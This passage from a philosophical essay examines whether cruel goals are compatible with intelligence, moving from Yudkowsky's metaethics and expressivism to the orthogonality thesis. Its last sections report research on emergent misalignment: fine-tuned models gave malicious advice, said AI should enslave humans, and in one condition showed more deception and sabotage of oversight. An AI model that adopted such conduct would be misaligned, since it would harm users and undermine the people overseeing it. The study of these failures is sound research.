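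That answer is better than Subhan allows, because all reasoning starts from assumptions, and a creature can reason perfectly from a false one. But if the Cannibals differ from humans only in their axioms, they may be reasoning flawlessly about something other than right and wrong, and the answer doesn't exclude this possibility, as Obert most needs it to. They may instead have false beliefs about right and wrong, but a difference in axioms doesn't always imply a mistake. A geometer who drops Euclid's axiom about parallel lines is describing a different kind of space, not making an error about flat surfaces.

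In *Could Anything Be Right?*, another 2008 essay, Yudkowsky borrows a test from the philosopher Donald Davidson. Someone who thinks that "beavers" live in deserts, are pure white and weigh 300 pounds has no beliefs about beavers, not even false ones, because a person must get some things right about a subject before he can be wrong about the rest. Yudkowsky applies the test to his younger self, who in 1999 thought he knew nothing about morality. For all he knew, it might require exterminating the human species, and in that case he saw no virtue in opposing it. Yudkowsky now thinks this was incoherent, since a person who knew nothing about what is right would have given the word "right" no meaning.

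The Cannibals do fairly well on Davidson's test. They think oath-breaking is wrong, they punish wrongdoers, and they feel bound by promises even when killing would be more fun. If a human translator rendered the word they apply to oath-breaking as "wrong", nobody would object, so they do seem to have beliefs about wrongness, many of them false. The test doesn't give an exact number of errors at which a speaker is no longer wrong but talking about something else, though it does suggest that the answer could differ between species.

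### The Pebblesorters and the Babyeaters

*Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* is Yudkowsky's parable about a species much further from humans. The Pebblesorters care above all about building correct heaps of pebbles and scattering incorrect ones, and they believe sorting pebbles is the only justified reason to eat, mate or trade. They can't say what makes a heap correct. Their ancestors followed a leader named Biko in building heaps of 91 pebbles, which later generations judged incorrect and scattered. Two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957, until a philosopher ended it by displaying a heap of 103 beside a heap of 19.

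The correct heaps are the ones with a prime number of pebbles, though Yudkowsky never says so in the parable. Heaps of 91 (7 × 13) and 1,957 (19 × 103) are therefore incorrect. The Pebblesorters have not noticed the pattern, but Biko was still wrong by the standard he and his critics shared. The Heap Relativists, a school of Pebblesorter philosophers, infer from the quarrelling that nothing makes a heap of 91 really incorrect, and by that standard they are wrong too. A human gardener who piles up eight stones contradicts none of them, because he was never trying to build a correct heap in their sense. Nobody would say he had made a moral discovery that they had missed.

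A third species is harder to classify. Yudkowsky wrote the novella *Three Worlds Collide* partly to illustrate his views on naturalistic metaethics, which tries to explain what morality is without appealing to anything outside nature. In its first chapter, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, the crew of a human starship meets crystalline creatures that eat their own children. The creatures' ancestors had children by the hundred and farmed too little food to raise them all, so the tribe culled its young and treated merciful parents as traitors. The children can talk, and they scream as the adults eat them. Their parents love them, and regard overcoming that love as the noblest thing a parent can do. The species now has the technology to prevent all births but one, and has chosen not to use it. Carlsmith stresses this choice because it means they endorse eating children on reflection, as part of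 their morality.

The Babyeaters need not be cruel, and unlike the cruel operator at the dam, they make a sacrifice in the full sense. What they mean by "good" is less clear. The ship's expert on alien psychology reports that they write "wrong" with the same symbol as "mercy", and that their word for "good" literally means "to eat children". If it meant only that, "eating children is good" would be as trivial as "eating children is eating children", and the humans could agree with it. But the aliens also use the word for strangers. When the human ship holds its fire, they send a message that the translation program renders as "YOU HAVE NOT KICKED US / THEREFORE YOU EAT BABIES". Perhaps they meant that the humans were good people. The expert thinks they may have literally believed that a species so peaceful must eat its young.

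The Babyeaters use their word to praise, honour and decide whom to trust, as humans use "good". One officer asks whether the crew could convince them that they are wrong. Another gently answers that he doesn't believe it works that way.

### Right as a fixed standard

Yudkowsky explains that answer in *The Meaning of Right* (2008) by distinguishing two-place words from one-place words. "Sexy" can be a two-place word, where whether it applies depends on both the thing and the judge, so a film star may be sexy to one person and not to another. It can also be a one-place word, where one particular judge's taste always decides whether it applies. Yudkowsky thinks "right" is a one-place word.

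A little notation makes this exact. Let S(x, m) be the score that an act x gets by the standard that a mind m uses. If "right" were a two-place word, killing for fun would be right for a Cannibal, because S(killing, Cannibal) is high. On Yudkowsky's account, a human speaker has already filled the second place with the human standard h, so that

R(x) = S(x, h).

A murder pill would replace h in the speaker's mind with something like the Cannibals' standard, c. He would then pursue acts for which S(x, c) is high, but R would still contain h, so killing would still not be right. The pill would change what he wants, and perhaps what he calls "right", but not what he meant by "right" before he took it.

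Yudkowsky thinks h is far too complicated for anyone to write down. It includes whether people live, are happy, control their own lives and get justice. It also includes the arguments that would change the speaker's mind if he heard them, so people can be wrong by their own standard, as he thinks the slaveholders of the past were. He compares this with a mind that sees 17 objects and automatically perceives the remainder after division by 5. The remainder is 2, and anyone who thinks it is 3 is mistaken, even though the objects aren't physically labeled with the number.

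On this account, "an agent desires cruelty" does not imply "cruelty is good", because the first statement is about the agent and the second is about h. Cruelty does badly by h, and would still not be good in a universe full of contented Caligulas. Yudkowsky denies that morality has any source outside human minds, but this is not quite the desire-based view. People's desires explain why they use h, but torture is bad because of what it does to the victim. Similarly, decisions by eighteenth-century Frenchmen explain how long a metre is, but not why a door is two metres high.

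A later essay, *By Which It May Be Judged* (2012), applies this account to disagreement. Three people find a pie in unclaimed territory. Yancy thinks each of them should get a third, Zaire wants all of it, and Xannon thinks a fair division would take everyone's idea of fairness into account. Yudkowsky sides with Yancy and notes that Xannon's definition is circular. He thinks people who quarrel about fairness may have reasoned badly from a standard they share, or one of them may have the facts wrong, perhaps believing that there are two pies. But they may also mean different standards by "fair", in which case they have no shared subject to disagree about and merely want different things. This last explanation fits the Cannibals, since Subhan has given them every fact and argument. His search for the faulty step was hopeless because the Cannibals were never trying to work out what humans call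 right.

### What the aliens can say in return

A Pebblesorter could make the same argument. He could say that heaps of eight would still be incorrect even if a pill made him love them, and he would be right, because eight is not prime. A Cannibal could say that slitting throats would still be splendid even if a drug made him squeamish, and this would also be true by the standard he means by "splendid". The fixed-standard account works equally well for everyone, so it can't show that the human standard is better than theirs.

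Yudkowsky replies that it *is* better, because "better" is another human word with h built into it, and h ranks life and consciousness above paperclips. He gives the same reply to the charge that the human standard is arbitrary. An arbitrary choice is one without a justification, and nothing humans would recognise as a justification favours filling the universe with paperclips. A machine that wants to do so is not arguing with humans. It computes what Yudkowsky mockingly calls "clippyflurphs", and saving a child does not produce any.

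This seems correct as a point about the words, but it offers little comfort. Every species' standard comes out best when judged by that same standard, so coming out best is no evidence in any species' favour. It also doesn't answer someone who wonders whether human morality is a mistake. Yudkowsky would ask what standard that person is using, and they would have no good answer, but they may still feel that their question was a real one.

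Pigliucci (2013), in *LessWrong on morality and logic*, attacks Yudkowsky's claim in *By Which It May Be Judged* that moral judgement is logic "all the way down". He accuses Yudkowsky of sneaking in the assumption that life and consciousness are better than paperclips. He argues that this assumption rests on the biology of conscious social animals, not on logic or physics, and that this biology supplies the axioms moral reasoning needs. Ian Pollock, one of his readers, suggested that the two disagree less than Pigliucci thinks, because Yudkowsky can accept that biology explains why humans care about this standard rather than another. Pollock is right, but the discomfort remains, because if biology supplies the axioms, a species with the Cannibals' biology has different ones.

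A more serious difficulty is that the account assumes human beings share h, or nearly so. Yudkowsky thinks neurologically intact humans have good reason to hope they do, since their brains are so alike, but he admits they might not. Suppose two people would still disagree, after a million years of thought, about whether it is wrong to eat animals. On his account, they have been talking about different things all along, which is much harder to accept about two neighbours than about a human and a Pebblesorter. It is also unclear what to say about the operator at the dam, who was human. If his standard was the ordinary human one, he was wrong by his own standard to drown the village. If he was a psychopath whose standard differed from the start, the villagers' relatives may be unable to tell him that he was wrong in any sense of the word that he uses.

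### The expressivist reply

The philosophers Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard explain the same judgements without appeal to a fixed standard. They are *expressivists*, a kind of noncognitivist, who think that a person who calls cruelty wrong expresses an attitude rather than reporting one. Their view seems at first to have trouble with the sentence "Cruelty would be wrong even if I liked it", because if wrongness depends on attitudes, a change of attitude should change what is wrong.

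Blackburn answers that the speaker is imagining a case in which he likes cruelty, but judging it by the attitudes he has now. A man who dreads becoming a drunk can say that it would be a bad life even if he came to enjoy it. He is saying what he thinks now of that life and his enjoyment of it, not predicting what he will think later. The sentence about cruelty likewise expresses opposition to cruelty in every situation, including those in which the speaker no longer opposes it.

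Gibbard reaches a similar result through norms and plans. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), he proposed that to call an act rational is to express one's acceptance of norms that permit it, and he later developed this into an account of planning. People can plan for circumstances they will never be in, so someone can plan to leave the prisoners alone if he is Caligula, with all of Caligula's tastes. When he says that Caligula ought not to torture anyone, he expresses that plan, which differs from the real Caligula's.

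On this view, humans and Space Cannibals disagree because their plans or attitudes conflict, even if they dispute no facts and neither side has reasoned badly. This is the expressivist's main advantage over Yudkowsky. But Nate Charlow, in *Metasemantic Quandaries* (2022), finds it a little hard to distinguish Gibbard's theory from a nuanced subjectivism, because of commitments that he thinks Gibbard could have avoided. If the two are the same, Gibbard's theory might lose this advantage, because a human who reports that he hates killing and a Cannibal who reports that he loves it can both be telling the truth.

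The aliens can also use the expressivist reply. To an expressivist, a Cannibal who says that killing would be splendid even if he hated it is expressing his current enthusiasm for it. If a human answers that he is mistaken, the expressivist takes this as a further, firm expression of opposition, which may disappoint people who hoped to show that the Cannibal had made an error.

### Moral Twin Earth

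The philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons designed a thought experiment in the early 1990s to test whether speakers like these disagree. It adapts Hilary Putnam's story about Twin Earth, a planet where the clear liquid in the rivers is XYZ, a different chemical from H₂O. The inhabitants call it "water". Most people judge that their word means something different from the English word, because they use it for a different substance. An earthling who says "Water is H₂O" and a twin who says "Water is not H₂O" can both be right, and they have nothing left to argue about once they learn the chemistry of the two liquids.

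Horgan and Timmons aimed their version at naturalists who treat moral words in the same way. *Moral Twin Earth* (2011), a short blog post on the argument, describes one such theory, on which "right" refers to whatever natural property causally regulates people's practices of praise and blame. Suppose that on Earth this property is maximising happiness. On Moral Twin Earth, people praise and blame one another much as humans do, but a different property regulates their practice, perhaps conformity to certain strict duties. If a human says it is right to kill one innocent person to save five, and a twin says it is not, the theory implies that they are talking about different properties and can both be right. But most people who hear the story judge that the human and the twin disagree, and that learning what regulates each word would not end their argument.

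According to Levy's *Moore on Twin Earth*, the Moral Twin Earth objection originally targeted the philosopher Richard Boyd's causal theory of moral reference. *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* reports that many philosophers think any version of naturalist realism the objection applies to is hopeless. Freiman (2014), in *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth*, explains one reason. Naturalist realists say that the natural facts entail the moral facts, but the thought experiment purports to show that their theories of meaning would let the moral facts differ between two worlds with the same relevant natural facts.

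Yudkowsky's account has the same problem, though it is not a causal theory. If the twins' standard differs from h, he must say that they and the humans merely want different things, the verdict most people reject.

Jorn Sonderholm has tried to explain the intuition away, and Horgan and Timmons defend it against him in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. David Merli offers naturalists three replies in *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002). He argues first that the example is underdescribed and loses its force when someone fills in the details, and second that people who take its stipulations seriously have reason to revise their first judgement. Third, he proposes that naturalists stay realists about moral judgements but become expressivists about the final "ought" with which a person finishes deliberating and acts. A human and a twin could then both speak truly about what is "right",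 while their conclusions about what to do about the innocent person still conflict.

This last proposal seems the most promising, because it also explains why the intuition varies with the species. The twins use their word to blame, to feel guilty and to decide what to do, so humans hear them as taking a side in a human argument. Babyeaters use theirs similarly, and readers of the story are appalled at them, as they would be at people who were terribly wrong. The Pebblesorters also use "correct" to decide what to do, but the word has no connection with anyone's welfare, and few readers want to argue with them about whether eight is a good number. Whether we sense a disagreement may depend on the role a word plays in a community, as well as on what the community applies it to.

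### Which concepts to use

If that is so, two communities could have words that play the same role in deciding what to do but apply to opposite things. Matti Eklund explores this possibility in *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017). Suppose the Cannibals have a word, "ought*", that settles what they do just as "ought" does for humans, and that "ought*" applies to killing for fun. Each side then follows its own word and is right in its own terms. A realist who thinks reality itself favours sparing people will want to say that the Cannibals have the worse concept.

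It is hard to say this without favouring one side. If humans ask which concept they *ought* to use, the answer will favour "ought", and if the Cannibals ask which one they *ought\** to use, it may well favour "ought*". The realist wants to ask a question that prejudges neither answer, but every word he could use belongs to one side or the other. Eklund takes seriously the idea that there is a real question here that nobody can put into words. He also considers the view that a normative word's role determines what it refers to, which would prevent the problem. Since "ought" and "ought*" have the same role, they would refer to the same thing, and at least one community would be wrong about it. That would give Obert the mistake he was looking for, but somebody would have to explain how a word's role could determine what it refers to when the Cannibals have used "ought*" in that role for their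 entire history and always applied it to killing.

### Three kinds of approval

A mind can want the deaths of innocents for their own sake, whatever it means by "good". If Velleman is right, it can want these deaths without regarding them as good in any respect. The Space Cannibals enjoy killing, and they would enjoy it just as much if they had no moral vocabulary. Concluding that their enjoyment makes killing good requires the desire-based view. The conclusion does not follow on Yudkowsky's account or the expressivists'.

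A mind that wants the deaths as a means to something else raises no puzzle about the meaning of "good" either. Suppose the Pebblesorters discover that human teeth make excellent pebbles. They would be dangerous to humans whether or not their word "correct" is a moral word. "Killing humans is good for heap-building" would be a claim about cause and effect, and the victims could see that it was true without approving of the killing or the heaps.

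Whether a mind can sincerely judge the sacrifice morally good depends on what "good" means. The Babyeaters are the clearest example. On Yudkowsky's account, they make no such judgement, because their word stands for a different standard, and only minds that share the human standard can judge a sacrifice morally good. A mind that shares it could still approve of some deaths, correctly or by mistake, as an official might when drowning 40 people to save 10,000. On the expressivist account, the Babyeaters do judge that eating their children is good, and humans who condemn it disagree with them. Most people's reaction to Moral Twin Earth favours the expressivist description, though Merli's proposal shows how someone could share that reaction and keep much of Yudkowsky's account. Under both descriptions, the children die and the Babyeaters' approval does not make their deaths good.

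## Whether intelligence rules out cruel goals

A storyteller can make a mind both brilliant and cruel, as Yudkowsky did with the Space Cannibals, but that doesn't show that such a mind could exist. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies that it could. Critics reply that a sufficiently intelligent mind would see that cruelty is wrong, or that a mind with cruel goals would never become that intelligent.

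### What the thesis claims

Bostrom describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". On a graph with orthogonal (perpendicular) axes, a point's position on one axis doesn't limit its position on the other. Similarly, he thinks almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction and planning, so a cruel genius would be an agent that is very good at finding ways to hurt people.

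He allows some exceptions. A very stupid system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, the Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong also excludes goals too cumbersome to use, such as one that takes the agent 20 years to consult. None of these exceptions covers cruelty. A mind needs some understanding of suffering to want others to suffer, but a highly intelligent mind would presumably have that.

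Bostrom's thesis fits well with David Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, because some desire is also necessary. If Hume was right, knowledge alone can't give a mind a new final goal. But the thesis doesn't depend on Hume's view. Even if some beliefs can motivate action on their own, a cruel agent might have a desire strong enough to outweigh them, or might become extremely intelligent without acquiring them.

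The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones people are likely to build. A reader of the blog post *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* commented that the thesis is obviously true if it means that somebody could in principle build a machine that demonstrates it, but obviously false if it means that every combination of intelligence and goal is equally easy to build.

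*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) distinguishes two versions of the orthogonality thesis. The strong version is that almost any goal is compatible with almost any level of intelligence in every environment. The weak version is only that each such combination is possible in some environment. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) gives an example against the strong version. A powerful AI captures a paperclip-maximising machine, reads its source code, and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. The captor will smash the machine and destroy every paperclip it comes across if the machine refuses, but will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it obeys. The machine calculates that obeying leads to more paperclips, so it rewrites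 its goal.

This example does not refute the weak version. The machine also changes its goal only because of a bribe and a threat, and never comes to see anything wrong with turning people into paperclips. A captor who loved cruelty could have used the same method to make it cruel.

### Armstrong's argument

Armstrong argues that, leaving aside the exceptions above, highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal. He begins with AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that collects as much reward as possible, whatever the reward is for. If causing pain earns it reward, it will cause pain as skilfully as it would cure diseases if that earned the reward instead.

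No computer could run AIXI, so Armstrong imagines a being with similar powers that wants pain and tries to design a machine to cause it. The machine must be able to exist in our universe. If the being succeeds, a highly intelligent cruel machine is possible, even though the being itself is not.

The argument assumes that the designer would succeed, which an opponent can deny. Armstrong replies that the opponent must then believe that no training or evolution could produce an efficient agent with the goal in question, and that a human society with a million years and huge resources could not build one. The opponent must also believe that a determined and well-equipped society could not achieve the goal itself. Armstrong thinks this last belief contradicts everything we know about human nature. He is plainly right about cruel goals, since human societies have organised torture and massacre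 very efficiently.

Armstrong next considers machines about as intelligent as people. A digital copy of a person's brain would have that person's goals, and human goals have included those of serial killers and of crowds who enjoyed public executions. Programmers could then give machines goals outside the human range. Armstrong suggests an "anti-agent" whose only goal is to thwart somebody else, even after that person has died, and notes that vengeful people already come close to this. These examples seem to show that human-level intelligence doesn't rule out cruel goals, though some are weaker evidence than others. His list of wicked scientists includes Shirō Ishii, who directed Japan's wartime biological weapons experiments on prisoners. Ishii may have wanted the weapons and been indifferent to the suffering, whereas people who went to executions for fun wanted to see somebody suffer.

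Armstrong argues against the idea that minds far more intelligent than any human would outgrow cruelty. A cruel designer who suspected this would happen would try to prevent it, so the idea is true only if every such attempt fails. He thinks the idea sounds plausible when people talk about "rational beings" but ridiculous when they talk about "superefficient algorithms", and he quotes an online commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry.

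His most persuasive argument uses an *oracle*, an AI that accurately answers questions about what would happen if someone took a given action. Suppose someone connects an oracle to a cruel machine of ordinary intelligence. The machine uses the oracle to find which of its options would cause the most suffering, then chooses it. Together they form a superintelligent agent with a cruel goal. Any superintelligence must be able to predict the consequences of its actions, so anyone who thinks this combination is impossible has to claim that this ability can't be used to pursue a cruel goal.

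An oracle that refused to help because it understood suffering would have a goal of its own. Anyone who argues that every oracle able to predict human lives would refuse has to explain why nobody could build one without that goal. Weather models, for example, predict floods but have no goal of preventing deaths. Armstrong claims to have made the thesis much more probable for machines that people could actually build, but not to have proved it.

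### Whether moral insight comes with intelligence

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected in 2021 that defenders of the thesis use "intelligence" in two senses. The defenders define it as skill at achieving goals, but they also warn about a superintelligence that surpasses people in virtually every domain, and ethics is one of those domains. Müller and Cannon consider a superintelligence whose only goal is to win at the board game Go. People who warn about such a machine readily imagine it realising that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, or that killing everyone would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it would realise these things but not that killing everyone would be bad.

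Häggström answers that the machine could consider the thought that killing everyone is bad without accepting it. More intelligence doesn't make anyone more likely to accept a false claim, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If the machine uses "bad" to mean "leading to fewer wins at Go", and killing everyone wouldn't reduce the number of wins, then it is false that killing everyone is bad. If "bad" means breaking the Ten Commandments, the machine can see that the killing would be bad and do it anyway, because it doesn't care about them.

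The machine could also reflect on whether winning at Go is worth caring about, but it would need a standard for deciding, and its only standard is how many games it will win. *Machines learning values* (Petersen 2020) argues that this problem is general. Learning means adjusting something to reduce error, and error requires a standard. If an agent adjusted its supposed final goal to meet a further standard, meeting that standard would have been its real final goal all along.

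Petersen also discusses an idea of Bostrom's that allows for moral learning. Bostrom imagines a machine whose final goal is to realise the values described in a sealed envelope. That goal never changes, but the machine's beliefs about what the goal requires might change a great deal. Similarly, someone who wants to do whatever is right could discover that he has been cruel. A coherent Caligula couldn't, because he never aimed to do what is right.

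*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* quotes a complaint from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that anyone who accepts the practical version of the thesis can't regard education as a means of moral improvement. But a reader of the post points out that most people already want to avoid hurting those around them. A child who learns that theft makes its victims suffer may therefore stop stealing, while a psychopath who learns the same thing will not.

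The philosopher Peter Railton offers empirical reasons to connect intelligence with morality. According to Dung, he cites cognitive deficits in psychopaths and suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethically relevant features depend on each other. If so, engineers might be unable to remove a machine's moral sensitivity without damaging its ability to solve problems.

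Dung replies that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals, not from moral reasoning. A superintelligence could answer moral questions better than anyone and have no interest in acting on its answers. People sometimes change their deepest goals after reflection, but Dung suggests that a machine's final goal may be more like the human drive to eat and breathe, which nobody loses through reasoning.

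This is a good answer to Müller and Cannon, but it answers Railton less completely. Railton suggests that a mind that learns its way to general intelligence will usually acquire moral sensitivity too. As Dung acknowledges, he doesn't claim that every possible superintelligence would be moral. Whether Railton is right depends on how minds learn, and evidence from psychopaths can't settle that for machines, because psychopaths learn with human brains.

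### Whether knowing what is right must move the knower

Häggström has set out the conditions under which a superintelligence would have to be moral:

1. Some moral claims are true whatever anyone desires or believes.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent would learn which ones are true.
3. Whoever sincerely judges an act right is thereby moved to do it.
4. So any sufficiently intelligent agent would be moved to act morally.

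He calls the combination of the first three claims the "Moral Realism Tall Order", and he is sceptical of it himself. But the first and third, moral realism and motivational internalism, both have many supporters among specialists in metaethics. Dung reports how these specialists answered the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers:

| Question | Accept or lean towards | Accept or lean towards the opposite | Other |
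|---|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | 65.35% | 25.88% | 11.40% |
| Motivational internalism | 41.18% | 44.80% | 16.74% |

The argument requires both realism and internalism. On these figures, between about 7% and 41% of metaethicists hold both views. If answers to the two questions were independent, the share would be about 27%. The real share is probably lower, because Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

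Many internalists hold a weaker view than the third premise. They think moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and that other motives can outweigh this motivation. A superintelligence might not be psychologically normal, and its desire for paperclips might be stronger than its desire to do right.

Dung's main reply grants the strongest form of internalism. He says that internalism concerns what counts as a sincere moral judgement, and doesn't predict how a mind will change as it becomes more intelligent. By definition, no bachelor has a wife, but a bachelor can still marry, and he then stops being a bachelor. Similarly, if a machine says that killing is wrong and then kills everyone to make paperclips, an internalist will conclude that it never sincerely judged killing wrong. Internalists can also accept that some amoralists write excellent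 ethics papers, while denying that these people make moral judgements.

A defender of the argument could appeal to the second premise and say that a machine that never sincerely judged killing wrong failed to learn something true, which seems odd for a superintelligence. But if a mind must know every moral truth to count as superintelligent, and knowing such a truth requires being moved by it, then superintelligences are moral by definition. People would then need another word for a machine that predicts and plans just as well but isn't moved by moral truths. Bostrom allows for such a machine when he says that an agent could be flawless at instrumental reasoning but lack some faculty needed to fully understand moral facts.

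*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, written by a moral realist, gives little weight to the fact that people can imagine a superintelligence with cruel goals. People can also imagine a genius who reasons superbly about everything except evolution, which he denies, but they should still expect a superintelligence to work out that evolution is true. The author expects it to work out moral truths in the same way, and puts the probability that the orthogonality thesis is correct at about 50%.

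The comparison is a fair warning against treating whatever we can imagine as likely. But someone who denies evolution will make bad predictions, for instance about how bacteria respond to drugs, and these give him a reason to reconsider. A cruel agent may have no such reason, because it may predict everything correctly, including how much its victims will suffer.

Even if all three premises are true, a moral superintelligence might still sacrifice innocent people. Häggström points to a passage in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) about the possibility that only pleasure is good. A machine that acted on this view would have reason to turn all the matter it could reach into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are far from the most efficient way to do this, so everyone would die. The machine would not be cruel, since it would kill people to increase the total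 amount of pleasure, not because it wanted them dead. Bostrom proposed a compromise in which the machine gets almost the entire accessible universe and humanity keeps the Milky Way. Häggström's three premises imply that a moral superintelligence would not act wrongly, but they leave open which acts are wrong.

### From "mine" to "anyone's"

Korsgaard and the philosopher Alan Gewirth try to derive morality from something that every agent already accepts, however strange its goals. In outline, Gewirth's argument in *Reason and Morality* (1978) is this:

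1. I act for purposes that I regard as good.
2. I can't achieve my purposes without freedom and well-being, so I must regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
3. I must therefore claim a right to them.
4. My ground for claiming this right is that I am an agent with purposes.
5. So I must accept that every other agent with purposes has the same right.

Armstrong mentions that András Kornai used this argument as a starting point for thinking about the morality of AI systems. If the argument works, an agent that kills innocent people for fun contradicts itself.

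Bernard Williams disputed the third step in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). An agent that needs its freedom will want others not to interfere, and may fight them if they do, but it needn't think that they have any duty or reason to hold back. A chess player may need her opponent to overlook a threat to his queen, but she doesn't think he ought to overlook it. Without the claim to a right, the argument supports only a much weaker conclusion about other agents. The operator at the dam can admit that the villagers have as much reason to protect their lives as he has to protect his, and still open the gates, because he has conceded only that they have a reason to stop him.

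Korsgaard tries to close this gap in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). She argues that people who act for reasons must value their own humanity, meaning their capacity to choose ends. She also argues that reasons, like the meanings of words, are essentially public, so nobody can treat his own humanity as a source of reasons while denying that other people's humanity is one too. On her view, a tormentor who understands his victim's plea to stop has a reason to stop.

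A person can understand someone's reason without sharing it. A goalkeeper understands why the striker wants to score, and this helps him prevent it. A torturer may need to understand his prisoner's reasons for wanting the pain to stop in order to exploit them. Korsgaard would have to show that he can't treat those reasons only as something to exploit and still make sense of his own. Critics find this the least convincing part of her argument.

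Artificial agents cast doubt on the second step as well. Bostrom points out that such an agent may place no final value on its own survival. A paperclip machine would let someone melt it down if this would produce more paperclips. It needs freedom only as it needs wire, and few people think needing wire gives anyone a right to it.

Even a sound version of the Kantian argument would show only that cruel agents are inconsistent, not that they can't exist, and plenty of capable people are inconsistent. To refute the orthogonality thesis, a Kantian would also need to show that this particular inconsistency makes an agent worse at prediction or planning.

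### Values that develop together with intelligence

Armstrong treats a goal as something a designer can choose and then attach to an intelligent system. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, thinks that no real intelligence works like this. He begins with the number of possibilities any agent faces. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, which gives

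30⁶⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁸⁸

possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. The real world offers far more possibilities than a chessboard. An agent must therefore notice what is relevant and ignore nearly everything else. In animals, according to Heylighen, values do this work. Pain and bitter tastes direct attention to what matters for survival, so knowledge and values evolved together.

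Heylighen argues that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, acquire values in a similar way. They learn to continue text written by people, and most public writing condemns murder. He thinks a model asked to complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is" would almost certainly not write "OK". He also thinks a machine that cared only about paperclips would face more possibilities than it could handle before it became dangerous.

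The argument gives good reason to think that an intelligent agent needs something to direct its attention, but cruel values can do that too. A skilled torturer notices what frightens his victim and ignores what doesn't. Chess programs also avoid searching every sequence of moves, using shortcuts that serve only to win, though Heylighen would say that such shortcuts don't carry over to other problems. His claim about language models is more specific and depends on what they learn from and how people train them afterwards.

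In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) considers whether AI systems might come to share human morality without anyone forcing them to. She thinks there is a decent chance that humans and machines will discover the same moral truths if those truths are like mathematical ones. But she insists that recognising an obligation doesn't compel anyone to fulfil it, which is also Dung's point about the amoralist. Machines might also develop rules like ours because such rules make cooperation possible. A species whose members freely killed one another would probably die out, so we can expect most social species to have a rule against killing within the group. That rule would protect humans only if machines counted them as part of the group or still needed their help.

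Sekatskaya recognises that a machine that could rewrite itself could delete its concern for humans once they were no longer useful. She compares this to taking a "Psychopathy Pill", which makes people stop caring about babies and perhaps start to enjoy killing them. Decent people would refuse the pill even for a reward, because they care about babies now. She argues that a machine that truly identified with its concern for humans would likewise refuse to delete that concern, provided that people stopped coercing the machine and recognised its rights.

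That may be right, but the same reasoning applies to every deeply held value, including cruel ones. Mr. Blonde, the robber who tortures a policeman for pleasure, would refuse a pill that made him compassionate. If minds tend to keep the values they identify with, the values they start with matter a great deal.

Häggström, who credits the idea to Armstrong, describes a mind's changing goals as a path through the space of all possible goals. If the orthogonality thesis is true, the path could end almost anywhere. If the Moral Realism Tall Order is true, it always ends at the one correct morality. There could also be a limited number of endpoints, and which one a mind reached would depend on its initial goals.

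### Capable models that turned malicious

The way engineers train an AI system largely determines its starting point. Dung notes that in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trying to get reward, engineers choose the reward separately from the learning method. The same methods can make a system very good at earning almost any reward. Some game-playing systems have learned to circle endlessly because this happened to score points. Dung leaves open whether a system could learn the full range of real-world abilities no matter which reward it was trained on.

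Language models offer another test, because they have broad abilities and their training data includes a great deal of moral advice. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues took models already trained to be helpful and harmless and trained them further (*fine-tuned* them) on a narrow task, using 6,000 requests for Python help, each answered with code that had a security flaw. None of the examples mentioned harming people. Afterwards, in response to questions unrelated to programming, the models sometimes produced malicious advice or statements that AI should enslave humans. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to eight selected questions about 20% of the time. *Nature* published a version of the study in January 2026.

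According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the researchers also ran controls in which fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The second control is more revealing because the code was still flawed and only its apparent purpose had changed. The effect seems to have depended on what the code implied about the sort of assistant that would write it without warning the user.

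At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect and extended it. They had GPT-4o generate 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers to each. They fine-tuned GPT-4o itself on either the correct answers or the incorrect ones. The incorrect answers made the model broadly misaligned and the correct ones did not. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice. They then varied the kind of training:

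| Further training | Result |
|---|---|
| Bad advice, given to a model without safety training | Broad misalignment |
| Reinforcement learning that rewarded bad advice | Broad misalignment |
| Exploiting flaws in the scoring of real coding tasks | No broad misalignment, but more deception and sabotage of oversight |
| Data written by humans | Broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original slightly misaligned |
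| 200 harmless examples, after training on insecure code | Misalignment fully suppressed |

Wang and colleagues' measure of misalignment covers more than cruelty. They counted answers to 44 questions as misaligned if they showed malicious intent to harm or control humans, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. One model trained on bad car advice answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. A greedy adviser who wished nobody any harm could have given the same answer. The overall scores therefore don't measure how often the models expressed a wish for suffering.

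### Why bad advice can turn into malice

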